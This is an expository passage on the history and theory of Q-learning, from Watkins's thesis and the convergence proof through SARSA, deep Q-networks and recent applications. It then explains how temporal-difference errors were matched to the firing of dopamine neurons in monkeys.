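TD-Gammon needed the rules of its game to choose a move, but an animal deciding whether to leave a hedge has no such rules. Q-learning doesn't need them because it learns a value for each action in each state. This *action value*, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward a learner can expect if it takes the action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The learner chooses the action with the highest value in its current state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe the learned values as estimates of the quality of particular actions in particular states.

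### A question about animals

Chris Watkins invented Q-learning in the late 1980s and tells the story in *Reinforcement Learning: some history*. From 1982 to 1985 he was, in his own words, a "thoroughly unsuccessful graduate student" at King's College, Cambridge, where he tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He left to work on expert systems and decision trees at the Philips research laboratory in Surrey, but still hoped to finish his doctorate.

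In 1987 Philips sent Watkins to a machine-learning workshop in Irvine, California. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. "Oh that's all been done," the speaker replied, and carried on. This was wrong, and as Watkins thought about it for the rest of the session, he realised that he had never seen any machine-learning research connected with animal learning. In the coffee break, Sutton told Watkins he liked the question and gave him some reprints, including the 1983 article on balancing a pole.

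Watkins read that article over and over on the flight home. The algorithm was simple, but it seemed unrelated to any other theory, and he felt sure that some framework explained why it worked. He found one in the Philips company library, which was luckily small and a little out of date. *Applied Dynamic Programming*, a 1962 book by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, introduced him to Markov decision processes and to methods for calculating the best policy for one. Those methods started from a complete description of the task. Watkins imagined a small animal living inside such a process, meeting one state at a time without knowing the structure of the process. He wondered whether it could learn the best policy and how much it would need to remember.

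Watkins found a family of possible methods that included the actor–critic, and Q-learning was the simplest of them. In the spring of 1989, Barto was on sabbatical at King's. He and Sutton commented on a draft of the thesis, and Barto became the external examiner. Barto would soon return to the United States, so Watkins had a deadline, and he submitted the thesis in May. It remained unpublished, so for some time Barto and Sutton posted photocopies to American researchers who asked for it.

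The thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), starts from behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce. Ecologists could use dynamic programming to calculate an animal's best policy, but Watkins thought it implausible that animals do such calculations themselves. He therefore looked for ways they might learn the same policies from experience. In one of his methods, the animal learns the values of actions directly, without a model of its environment, and has to remember situations and actions only for a short time.

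Watkins's lecture slides illustrate the difficulty with a rat on its way to a cup of food. Halfway there, the rat has received nothing, so a theory has to explain why it doesn't learn that going halfway brings no reward, and stop setting out. A theory can avoid this problem by treating the whole run as a single trial, but then it has to explain how the rat knows where a trial begins and ends.

Biologists were slow to take up the thesis's question. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) wrote that how learning contributes to optimal behaviour was still largely an open question, and noted that much of evolutionary biology assumes animals inherit their best strategies. Frankenhuis and colleagues (2019) described the links between behavioural ecology and reinforcement learning as only just emerging.

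### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming breaks a long decision problem into single steps by working out how much each state is worth. For example, a task might have two states, A and B. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while going right gives no reward and leads to B. B has four actions, all of which end the task. One gives a reward of 4, and the other three give none. The discount factor is 0.9.

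The calculation works backward from B, where the best action is worth 4. Going right from A is therefore worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Going left is worth 1, so the best policy is to go right and then take the action worth 4. If going right led to B only half the time and otherwise to a dead end, it would be worth 1.8, still more than going left.

The general form of this reasoning is the *Bellman optimality equation*:

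Q\*(s, a) = the average of r + γ max Q\*(s′, b)

- Q\*(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.
- s′ is the state that follows, and "max" picks the highest value among the actions b available there.
- The average covers every reward and next state that the action might produce, weighted by their probabilities.

Temporal-difference learning is based on a similar equation for the value of a state under whatever policy the learner follows. The equation for Q\* describes the best policy because it includes the maximum. Although Q\* appears on both sides, exactly one set of action values satisfies the equation.

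Many tasks have no fixed end to work backward from, because the learner can return to earlier states. Dynamic programming can then start with arbitrary guesses, put them into the right-hand side of the equation for every state and action, and repeat with the results. Each of these passes is called a sweep. An error in the next state's value is multiplied by 0.9 when it enters the present state's value, so every sweep reduces the largest error by at least 10%. After 44 sweeps, less than 1% of the original error remains.

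Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, stress that dynamic programming is not a learning method, because it requires all the probabilities and average rewards in advance. It is also hard to apply to large tasks. If ten measurements describe a state and each has ten possible levels, there are ten billion states. Bellman called this growth in the number of states the "curse of dimensionality".

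Others had connected dynamic programming with learning before Watkins. Witten's 1977 rule was part of a controller for Markov decision processes, and in the same year Paul Werbos suggested methods for approximating dynamic programming, which he called "heuristic dynamic programming". The idea of giving each action its own value was older still. In 1950, Shannon had suggested that a chess program could use a function of a position and a move to decide whether the move was worth exploring. Long-Ji Lin also developed Q-learning independently of Watkins. But Watkins analysed these possibilities systematically in his thesis, and his rule for learning optimal action values was simple enough for mathematicians to study.

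### The Q-learning rule

A learner that does not know the task's probabilities cannot calculate the average in Bellman's equation. It can use the one reward and the one next state that it actually gets. It does not know the true action values either, so it uses its current estimates of them. Because a single outcome may be lucky or unlucky, it moves its old estimate only part of the way towards the new one:

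new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − old Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is a temporal-difference error for actions. In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, and each step changes only the entry for the action just taken. Over many visits, the updates gradually average lucky and unlucky outcomes, whereas dynamic programming calculates that average directly.

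The learner in the following table starts with every value at zero and a learning rate of 0.5. It tries each route from A several times, and for now it always takes the rewarded action when it reaches B.

| Tries of each route | Left from A | Right from A | Paying action in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 2.475 | 3.75 |

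On the first trip to the right, the learner gets no reward for leaving A and arrives in a state where all values are still zero, so "right" stays at 0. The reward of 4 then raises the value of the rewarded action in B to 2. At this point "left" has the higher value in A, 0.5 to 0. On the second trip, the best action in B is worth 2, so the new estimate for "right" is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and its value moves halfway there, to 0.9. "Right" now has the higher value, 0.9 to 0.75. With more trips, "right" approaches its true value of 3.6 and "left" approaches 1.

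Humphrys's *How Q-learning works* adapts an example from one of Watkins's talks, in which an animal learns its way to a waterhole. Value spreads back along the path one step at a time, as in temporal-difference learning. Even a hundred steps away, heading for the water eventually has a positive value, although with a discount factor of 0.9 it is less than 0.00003 of the reward. This spread of value is also an answer to the puzzle of the rat, which keeps running because the halfway point has become valuable.

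A step in the wrong direction also gets a positive value, because Q-learning calculates each action's value as if the animal will make the best choices afterwards. If the animal can step back, the mistake adds two steps, and the wrong action is worth 0.81 times as much as the right one. The values of good and bad actions often differ this little, so small errors in the estimates can reverse their order.

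Besides the table, the learner has to remember only its last state and action, yet it can learn to pursue rewards many steps ahead. Humphrys notes that it must visit states repeatedly to do this. Researchers call such methods *model-free*, because the learner cannot predict what its actions will lead to and relies on stored values. A *model-based* learner works out the consequences of its actions from a model of the world. The two approaches can be combined. In 1990 Sutton described Dyna, a family of programs that learn a model from experience and use it to plan. Q-learning can learn from imagined steps supplied by such a model in the same way as from real ones.

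### Exploring without spoiling the values

After one try of each route, the learner in the example preferred left. If it always took the action with the highest value, it would now go left for ever. The value of "left" would rise to 1, and "right" would stay at 0 even though the table already has an action worth 2 in B. A learner therefore has to *explore*, sometimes taking actions that look worse. A common rule is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one, say, 10% of the time.

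Exploration can make good actions look bad, but Q-learning avoids this problem. Suppose that on its third trip to the right, the learner tries one of the useless actions in B and gets no reward for the whole trip. The value of "right" still rises to 1.8, because Q-learning updates it with the best value in B, which is 3. The exploratory choice affects only the value of the useless action.

Because of this, Q-learning can learn the values of the best policy while following a different one, which researchers call *off-policy* learning. A learner that always chose at random would take the rewarded action in B only a quarter of the time. Going right would bring it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average, less than the 1 it gets from going left. Q-learning would still learn from this random behaviour that going right is worth 3.6 to a learner that takes the best actions afterwards. Off-policy learning also lets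 a program learn from old records or from watching someone else.

SARSA, which Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced in 1994, is an *on-policy* method. Its name stands for the state, action, reward, next state and next action that go into each update. It uses the value of the action the learner actually takes in the next state, rather than the best value there. If the learner tries a useless action in B on its third trip, SARSA moves its estimate of "right" halfway from 0.9 to 0, giving 0.45, and the learner goes back to preferring left. For the learner that always chooses at random, SARSA's estimate of "right" would average 0.9, which is correct if it keeps choosing that way.

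Singh and colleagues (2000) explain that off-policy methods can, at least in principle, separate exploration from control, unlike on-policy methods such as SARSA. A proof that SARSA finds the best policy must therefore specify more about how the learner explores. SARSA finds that policy if exploration fades away slowly enough for the learner to keep trying every action.

SARSA can still be the better choice while a program is learning. In a standard demonstration, a program walks across a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and sends the program back to the start. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, which would be best if the program never moved at random. But it sometimes does, so it sometimes falls. SARSA takes these random moves into account and learns a longer path away from the edge, so it collects more reward during training.

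The actor–critic of 1983 was on-policy too, since its critic predicted the reward that would follow if the actor kept behaving as it did, including its exploratory actions. Barto, Sutton and Watkins relate it to a form of dynamic programming that evaluates a policy and then improves it. Q-learning needs only one table of action values instead of a separate actor and critic. But it has to find the highest action value in each state, which is easy with four actions and hard for a robot arm whose joints can move by any amount. An actor avoids that search by producing an action directly.

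Off-policy learning leaves open how the learner should explore, which matters a great deal. Watkins's slides show Q-learning in a grid with a goal that gives a reward of 1 and a puddle to avoid. Each step carries a penalty of 0.001, or 0.02 in the puddle, and every value starts at zero. On its first trial, the program wanders at random but slightly avoids its own tracks, because the penalties lower the values of steps it has tried below those of steps it hasn't. Later it develops what Watkins calls "path habits", in which routes it found early by chance can shape its behaviour for a long time, and it may never visit some parts of the grid.

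The starting values strongly affect how much the program explores. If they are too low, it settles on the first decent route it finds. If they are too high, every untried action looks better than those it has tried, so it tries everything. This does no harm in a small grid but takes far too long in a large one. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is in a sense only "half an algorithm", and that controlling exploration is the other half.

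### The convergence theorem

Watkins's thesis sketched a proof that Q-learning finds the true action values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, contacted him to point out that it had not shown that the values converge *with probability 1*. Convergence with probability 1 means that in every run, except for a set of runs with total probability zero, the values get arbitrarily close to the true ones and stay there. Weaker kinds of convergence would allow a run to keep straying occasionally, even if its values were probably close at any given time. Watkins and Dayan proved the stronger result in a joint article in 1992.

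Their theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1 under the following conditions:

- The task is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, and there is a limit to how large a reward can be.
- The discount factor is below 1. The article also sketches an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end.
- The learner keeps a separate table entry for each action in each state.
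- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition means that the learning rate has to shrink, but not too fast. If the paying action in B pays 8 half the time and nothing otherwise, it is still worth 4 on average. With a constant learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of zero, the estimate can never settle, because it is at least 4 each time the action pays and at most 4 each time it doesn't. Rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink too fast. They add up to only 1, so an action that always pays 4 would end up with a value of about 2.84. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the condition, and they make each estimate a simple average of everything the learner has seen. The original example works with a constant rate only because it involves no chance.

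Trying every action in every state infinitely often is a strong requirement, but Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee success with less when outcomes are random. However many times an action has failed, the failures might be bad luck. The experiences do not have to form a continuous sequence, so the theorem also covers a learner that jumps from one part of the task to another.

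The theorem applies only in the limit, and learning can be very slow. Humphrys considers an animal that averages its experience in this way and has walked from one place to the next 100 times before it discovers that the second place is close to water. The 100 old zeros stay in the average, so the animal needs another 100 visits to bring the value of that step to half its proper level.

Watkins and Dayan prove the theorem with an imaginary card game. After each step, someone writes the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate on a card and puts it on top of a pile. The bottom card shows the starting values. The pile then serves as its own task. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the current state and that action, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward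 on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value, and the game ends.

Suppose the player goes right from A, using the example's pile after two tries of each route. Half the time, the coin toss selects the card from the second trip, which leads to B, where only the card from the first trip is left. That card gives a reward of 4 on heads, and the player gets the starting value of 0 on tails, so B is worth 2, or 1.8 after discounting. Otherwise, the player reaches the card from the first trip or the bottom card, and neither leads to a reward. Going right is therefore worth half of 1.8, or 0.9, the same value that Q-learning gave it.

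Whatever the learner has experienced, its Q-values are the true optimal values of the card game. As the pile grows, the chances and average rewards in the card game approach those of the real task, so the optimal values of the game approach those of the task. This part of the proof requires the learning-rate conditions. The theorem also covers TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, because Q-learning becomes TD(0) when each state has only one action.

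Keeping experiences on cards also lets a learner learn faster, because it can use each one more than once. In the example, the learner could reuse the card for its first trip to the right as soon as that trip was over. The paying action in B would by then have a value of 2, so the value of "right" would rise to 0.9 immediately, and the learner would not go through a period of preferring left. Watkins and Dayan warn that reuse makes what the learner learns depend more on the particular luck it has had. If it reused its cards forever, it would learn the best policy for a world in which everything happened exactly as often as in its own experience.

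### Why the guarantee fails without a table

Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table. A program can instead use a neural network or some other formula to estimate action values from features of the state, as TD-Gammon did for positions. The theorem then no longer applies, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly in such cases. Bradtke described an early example in 1992, using two similar methods based on Q-learning on a standard class of control problems. One provably found the best controller, but the other was guaranteed to do so only if it started close enough to the right answer.

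Updating one state's value now changes other values too, which can push the estimates away from the right answer. Suppose a program has a single adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of one state as w and of the next as 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the task, and there is never any reward, so the right answer is w = 0. If w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target for the first state's value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The program therefore raises w, but this raises the second state's value twice as fast, so the target moves further away. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update at the first state increases w by 8%.

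An update at the second state instead cuts w by 40%, because no reward follows that state. If the program updates both states equally often, w shrinks to zero. But if it updates the first state ten times for each update of the second, w grows by about 30% in each round, without limit.

An on-policy learner reaches the second state every time it leaves the first, so its updates stay in balance. Off-policy learning doesn't guarantee this balance, because the experience may come from a policy that visits states in quite different proportions. Researchers use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of approximate values, learning from one's own predictions and off-policy data. Q-learning with a neural network has all three, whereas TD-Gammon, which learned from its own play, had only the first two.

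The maximum in the rule also tends to make Q-learning overestimate values. Suppose that four actions are all truly worth 1, and that a program estimates them at 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The estimates are right on average, but Q-learning picks the highest and uses 1.4 to update its estimate for the previous state. With a table, more experience eventually removes these errors, but a network keeps producing new ones, and the maximum keeps selecting estimates that are too high. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value.

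### Deep Q-networks

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company in London, combined Q-learning with a deep neural network that learned to play seven Atari video games. Their 2015 *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the work to 49 games. The *deep Q-network*, or DQN, took in the last four screen images and produced a value for each joystick action. Its reward was the change in the score, with every increase counted as +1 and every decrease as −1 so that the same settings would work for every game.

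The DeepMind researchers took two main precautions against instability. First, the program stored its last million steps and learned from random samples of them, much like reusing Watkins and Dayan's cards. This technique, which Lin had introduced in 1992, is called *experience replay*. It prevents the network from learning from long runs of nearly identical images, which would pull all its values towards whatever was happening at the moment. Second, the program used an older copy of the network to calculate the value of the next state, and replaced that copy with the current version only every 10,000 updates. An increase in one estimate therefore did not immediately raise its own target.

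On the game Breakout, Mnih and colleagues tested the program with and without these precautions:

| Version of the program | Score on Breakout |
| --- | --- |
| Replay and older copy | 317 |
| Replay only | 241 |
| Older copy only | 10 |
| Neither | 3 |

Neither precaution restores the guarantee. In the example with w and 2w, an older copy would hold the target at 1.8 for a while, but the next copy would raise it to 3.24, so the estimates would still grow without limit if the program updated only the first state. The DQN worked because such growth was uncommon in practice.

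The program reached at least 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points. Random moves almost never achieve this, and the program still lacked a better way to explore, which Watkins's algorithm had not supplied. In 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind program that also learned action values, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection, partly because it received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

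### Games, robots and language models

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici and colleagues (2025) removed the DQN's store of past steps and its older copy of the network. Their program plays many copies of a game at once and uses layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range. They proved that this kind of normalization can make temporal-difference learning stable even with off-policy data. This partly restores, under further conditions, the guarantee that Q-learning lost when networks replaced tables. Their program also trained up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN.

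In robotics, the most common methods based on Q-learning add an actor, which learns to choose movements, because the machine cannot compare infinitely many of them. In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning*, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms to assemble computer parts and flip objects in a pan, among other tasks, with one to two and a half hours of practice on each. A person gave demonstrations and took over when the robot was going wrong. Because the method learned action values off-policy, it could learn from the person's movements as well as the robot's own.

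Q-learning still struggles with long tasks. In *Q-Learning Is Not Yet Scalable* (2025), Seohong Park attributes this to its reliance on its own predictions. Each target contains an estimate that may be wrong, and the errors add up as they pass back from step to step. Park and colleagues trained programs on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated tasks and found that standard methods stopped improving well before they had mastered the longest tasks. Methods that needed fewer backward updates, for example because they passed value back over several steps at a time, did much better. Sutton's random-walk experiments had given similar evidence in 1988.

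Q-learning plays a much smaller part in language models, which developers mostly train with policy-gradient methods that adjust the probabilities of responses directly. A language model already produces a probability for each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words or word fragments, and turning these into action values is awkward. Q-learning looks more useful when a model acts in many steps and trial and error is slow or expensive. To train an agent to operate a phone, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, used recorded interactions to learn how much each tap or typed entry was worth, then trained the agent to imitate the best of several actions it had proposed.

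## How was the temporal-difference error linked to dopamine?

While Watkins was working on Q-learning in the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz was recording single dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. Many researchers already associated dopamine with reward, but the neurons did not fire every time a monkey got something it liked. In the early 1990s, theorists at the Salk Institute in California noticed that the firing resembled the temporal-difference error.

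### Dopamine neurons

Most dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, run to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. The axons branch so widely that a few cells can influence a very large area. This arrangement is better suited to sending one simple message, such as a single number, to many places at once than to sending each place detailed instructions.

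Schultz, Dayan and Montague's 1997 paper *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* described several kinds of evidence connecting midbrain dopamine neurons with reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the dopamine pathways through an electrode, and often prefer this to food or sex. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on other neurons. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food. Losing midbrain dopamine neurons also causes severe movement problems, but researchers who recorded from these areas had found no systematic relationship between the firing and the details of a movement. To find out what the neurons were doing from moment to moment, researchers had to record from them while an animal was learning and receiving rewards.

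### Schultz's recordings

In an experiment that Schultz published with Ranulfo Romo in 1990, a monkey reached into a box it could not see into. Sometimes it touched a piece of apple on the end of a wire, and sometimes only the wire. More than 80% of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the monkey touched food. They did not respond to the arm movement or to the bare wire.

In another condition, the door of the box opened to signal that the monkey could reach in. Once the monkey had learned this signal, 77% of the neurons fired when the door opened and did not respond when the monkey touched the food. Opening the door outside the task had no effect on the neurons. The apple was as good as before, so the neurons could not simply have been measuring how good it was.

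Schultz and his colleagues also followed this change as it happened. When a light came on, a monkey had to move its hand from a resting key to a lever, and half a second after it pressed the lever, it got a drop of fruit juice. Across this and similar tasks, the recordings showed three patterns:

- **Unexpected juice.** Early in training, the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived and responded little to the light.
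- **Expected juice.** After several days of training, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer changed the firing.
- **Missing juice.** When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its background rate at the moment when the juice would have come.

The dip could come more than a second after the light, with no sound or sight in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

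According to Schultz and colleagues, each kind of response occurred in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons. The neurons behaved much alike and responded the same way to apple and juice. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salty water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts. New sights and sounds did, but usually only the first few times.

Two further results were harder to interpret. In some tasks, one light showed the monkey which of two levers to press, and a second light showed it when to press. If the second light always came exactly one second after the first, trained monkeys' neurons did not respond to it. If the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, they did. The second light came before the juice in both tasks, so a light that signalled reward did not always produce a burst.

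The neurons also did not fire more between the light and the juice. Schultz and his colleagues concluded in 1993 that dopamine neurons do not encode the expectation of reward, apparently because they thought neurons that did would keep firing while the monkey waited.

### From eye movements and bees to dopamine

In 1991 Peter Dayan, Watkins's co-author on the convergence proof, moved from Edinburgh to the Salk Institute, where he joined Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski. The three theorists were interested in groups of neurons that spread chemicals such as dopamine over large areas of the brain, and in what the receiving cells might learn from this signal.

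Montague, Dayan and colleagues first applied the idea to the developing brain. In *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development*, they simulated an eye learning to move before it had any visual experience. Many neurons are active together for no useful reason, which was a problem for the common theory that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. The simulation therefore changed a connection only in proportion to a temporal-difference error that it broadcast to the whole network.

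In one run, unequal connections to the eye muscles pulled the eye into the upper right corner, where it stuck. Eye movements counted as reward, so the network kept predicting a reward that did not come. The resulting negative errors weakened all the connections, with those causing the imbalance weakening fastest, until the eye could move again. The 1993 article also noted that Schultz's recent recordings resembled what Sutton and Barto's theory of conditioning would predict.

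The next model was of a bee. In honeybees, a single neuron called VUMmx1 branches throughout the brain and fires when the bee tastes sugar. Artificially stimulating this neuron can replace sugar in conditioning experiments. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski built a model around a neuron of this kind in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning* and compared it with bumblebees that the ecologist Leslie Real had studied.

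Real's bees visited artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so both colours were worth the same on average. The bees still made 85% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real swapped the colours, the bees changed their preference within one to three visits.

The model bee stored a nectar prediction for each colour. After each visit, it compared the nectar it received with its prediction and used the error to correct that prediction. It tended to choose the colour with the higher prediction. Its learning rate was 0.9, so a single empty yellow flower cut its prediction for yellow by nine-tenths. The model also valued each extra microlitre of nectar less than the one before, so 6 microlitres were worth less than three times as much as 2. It chose blue on 83% of its visits. After the swap, this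 fell to 20%, compared with 23% for the real bees.

This close match supports the idea that one broadcast error can guide both learning and choice. But it gives little support to temporal-difference learning in particular, because the theorists simplified the model for this comparison so that it learned only when the bee landed. The simplified rule did not compare successive predictions, and amounted to the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a single cue.

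By 1995 the group was applying the full theory to dopamine. In *Predictive Hebbian Learning*, presented at a conference on the theory of machine learning, Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague suggested that dopamine neurons might signal the temporal-difference error. The signal would train both predictions and actions, as in the actor–critic program that had learned to balance a pole. Others had similar ideas. That year Barto published a chapter on how the actor–critic might relate to the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum, and another, with James Houk and James Adams, in the same book.

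*A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) set out the full argument. Montague recalled in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013) that journals had rejected the paper seven times. In 1997, Dayan and Montague joined Schultz to present the theory together with his recordings in *Science*, and this shorter article became the standard statement of the dopamine prediction-error hypothesis.

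### The model step by step

The model must reproduce a dip that comes at exactly the right time, more than a second after a brief light. A single stored value for the light could not do this, so Schultz and colleagues divided the time after the light into short steps and gave each step its own unit. Unit 1 is active only one step after the light comes on, unit 2 only two steps after, and so on. Sutton and Barto had already used this device, which they called a *complete serial compound*, in their work on conditioning.

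Each unit has an adjustable weight, which stands for the strength of a connection in the brain. The prediction at time t adds up the weights of the active units:

V(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + …

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if unit i is active at time t and 0 if it is not. With one light, only one unit is active at a time, so the prediction five steps after the light is simply w₅. The model then calculates the usual error:

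δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the theorists assumed that a dopamine neuron's firing equals its background rate plus δ. A positive error then appears as a burst and a negative one as a dip. At the end of the trial, each weight changes by the learning rate times the error at the moment when its unit was active:

change in wᵢ = η × Σ xᵢ(t)δ(t)

Suppose juice worth 1 arrives 20 steps after the light, the learning rate is 0.3, there is no discounting, and all the weights start at zero. On the first trial, the only error occurs when the juice arrives, and it equals 1. Unit 20 is active at that moment, so its weight rises to 0.3. Value then spreads back by one unit per trial, as it did through the three-state chain, until all 20 weights are close to 1.

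The process stops at the light because the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, and no unit is active beforehand that could learn to predict it. The jump in prediction from 0 to 1 therefore remains a surprise, however long training continues. The table below compares the errors with the recordings.

| Moment | Reward | Next prediction | Present prediction | Error | Recorded firing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
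| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Wait between light and juice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Background rate |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Background rate |
| Juice missing, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The first burst comes from the reward term, and the burst at the light comes from the next prediction. The dip comes from the present prediction, which no reward offsets when the juice fails to arrive. The third row explains the quiet interval that had led Schultz to doubt that dopamine neurons encode expectation. The monkey's expectation of juice stays constant throughout the wait, so the error is zero. Montague and colleagues concluded that a brain can hold an expectation without representing it as steady firing in these neurons.

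The Rescorla–Wagner rule would also give a positive error for unexpected juice, no error for expected juice and a negative error for missing juice. But it compares predictions only with the reward, and no reward arrives with the light, so it can't explain the burst there. That burst is therefore the main evidence in these recordings for a temporal-difference error rather than a simpler prediction error.

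The simulations matched the pattern in the table. The 1997 text describes a single cue with reward 20 steps later, but the graph's caption gives two cues, at steps 10 and 20, and reward at step 60. During training, the large error moved from the reward to the earliest cue. Omitting the reward on one trial produced a large negative error at the time it was expected. In the 1996 simulations, the response to the cue also disappeared about 50 trials after the reward stopped.

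The earlier article also simulated the tasks with two lights. When the second light always came ten steps after the first, the model's error at the second light disappeared with learning. When the delay varied between nine and eleven steps, some error remained around the second light, because the model could not learn exactly when it would come. This error was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Montague and colleagues pointed out that negative errors would hardly show in neurons with a low background firing rate, so in an average over many trials the neurons would appear to respond to the second light, as Schultz had found.

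In the model, the error moves from the juice back to the light through every step in between during learning. Schultz's group had not seen this movement in their recordings, reporting instead that the burst disappeared at the juice and appeared at the light. Montague and colleagues replied that the error spreads out as it travels, so it might be too weak to detect. Their simulation had 13 steps between light and juice and a learning rate of 0.3. With these numbers, the error halfway along never exceeds about a fifth of the original burst. This makes the reply plausible, but it also meant that the recordings could not yet confirm the gradual movement, one of the theory's most distinctive features.

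The theory also proposed that dopamine trains actions, just as the critic's error trains the actor. The 1997 article describes a simpler use of the error, in which an animal continues what it is doing while the error is positive and otherwise tries a random action. Bacteria find food in a similar way, by swimming in the same direction while conditions improve and changing direction when they do not.

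### What the model predicted

Schultz and colleagues considered a task in which one light leads to a second light and then to juice. They predicted that the burst would move to the first light, and that if the experimenter then left out the second light, firing would dip when that light was due.

The first prediction was fairly safe, because neurons in the task with the fixed one-second delay had already stopped responding to the second light. The second was riskier, because no juice is due at that moment. It follows from how the two lights share the prediction. If the monkey learns about both together, the units for each light contribute half of the total prediction of 1 after the second light comes on. If the second light fails to appear, the prediction drops from 1 to 0.5, giving an error of −0.5. If the juice still comes, it is worth 0.5 more than the model now predicts, so a small burst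 should follow.

The 1996 article predicted that if the juice came early, the neurons would fire a burst at the new time and dip at the old time. The burst would occur because the model does not yet predict juice at the new time, and the dip because its timing units keep counting after the juice arrives. Jeffrey Hollerman and Schultz soon tested this by moving the juice half a second earlier or later. The neurons fired a burst at the new time whether the juice was early or late, but they dipped at the old time only when it was late. After early juice, their activity gave no sign that the monkey still expected any.

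The 1997 article mentions this result in a note, but its main text states that the model accounts for changes in the time of reward, which is only partly true. Montague and colleagues had already warned that the predicted dip, unlike the burst, depended on how the model represented time. The failure therefore counts against the row of units used to represent time more than against the temporal-difference error. A model in which juice switches off the remaining units would not produce the extra dip. But if theorists can adjust the representation of time to fit each new result, the theory becomes harder to test, as later critics have stressed.

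The model also predicted how people would play a card game with two decks, in which the pay-offs depended on how many of the player's last 40 cards had come from deck A. A player would earn most by taking about 80% of cards from A, but this meant accepting worse cards for a while. The model, which followed its immediate prediction errors, settled at taking between 30 and 41% from A. In preliminary experiments, most people also got stuck in that range, and only a minority found the better strategy.

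Schultz, Dayan and Montague acknowledged gaps in their account. They wrote that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over long periods. They also did not know which system dealt with unpleasant events, since few dopamine neurons seemed to respond to signs of them. The model did not explain responses to novelty either. And because a single number does not distinguish between kinds of reward, an animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty.

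### How surprising was the match?

Barto considers the match remarkable because computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning "in total absence of any knowledge" of how dopamine neurons behave. He thinks this "unplanned correspondence" suggests that the algorithms capture something significant about the brain's reward system. The dates support his claim that the algorithms were developed independently. Barto, Sutton and Anderson published the pole-balancing program in 1983 and Sutton published his general theory in 1988, before the recordings of neurons during learning appeared in 1992 and 1993.

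But the 1997 article acknowledges that behavioural data from animals originally inspired the algorithm. If the method describes how animals learn, their brains must do something equivalent, so finding traces of it there would be less surprising than finding traces of an algorithm that engineers had invented for an unrelated purpose.

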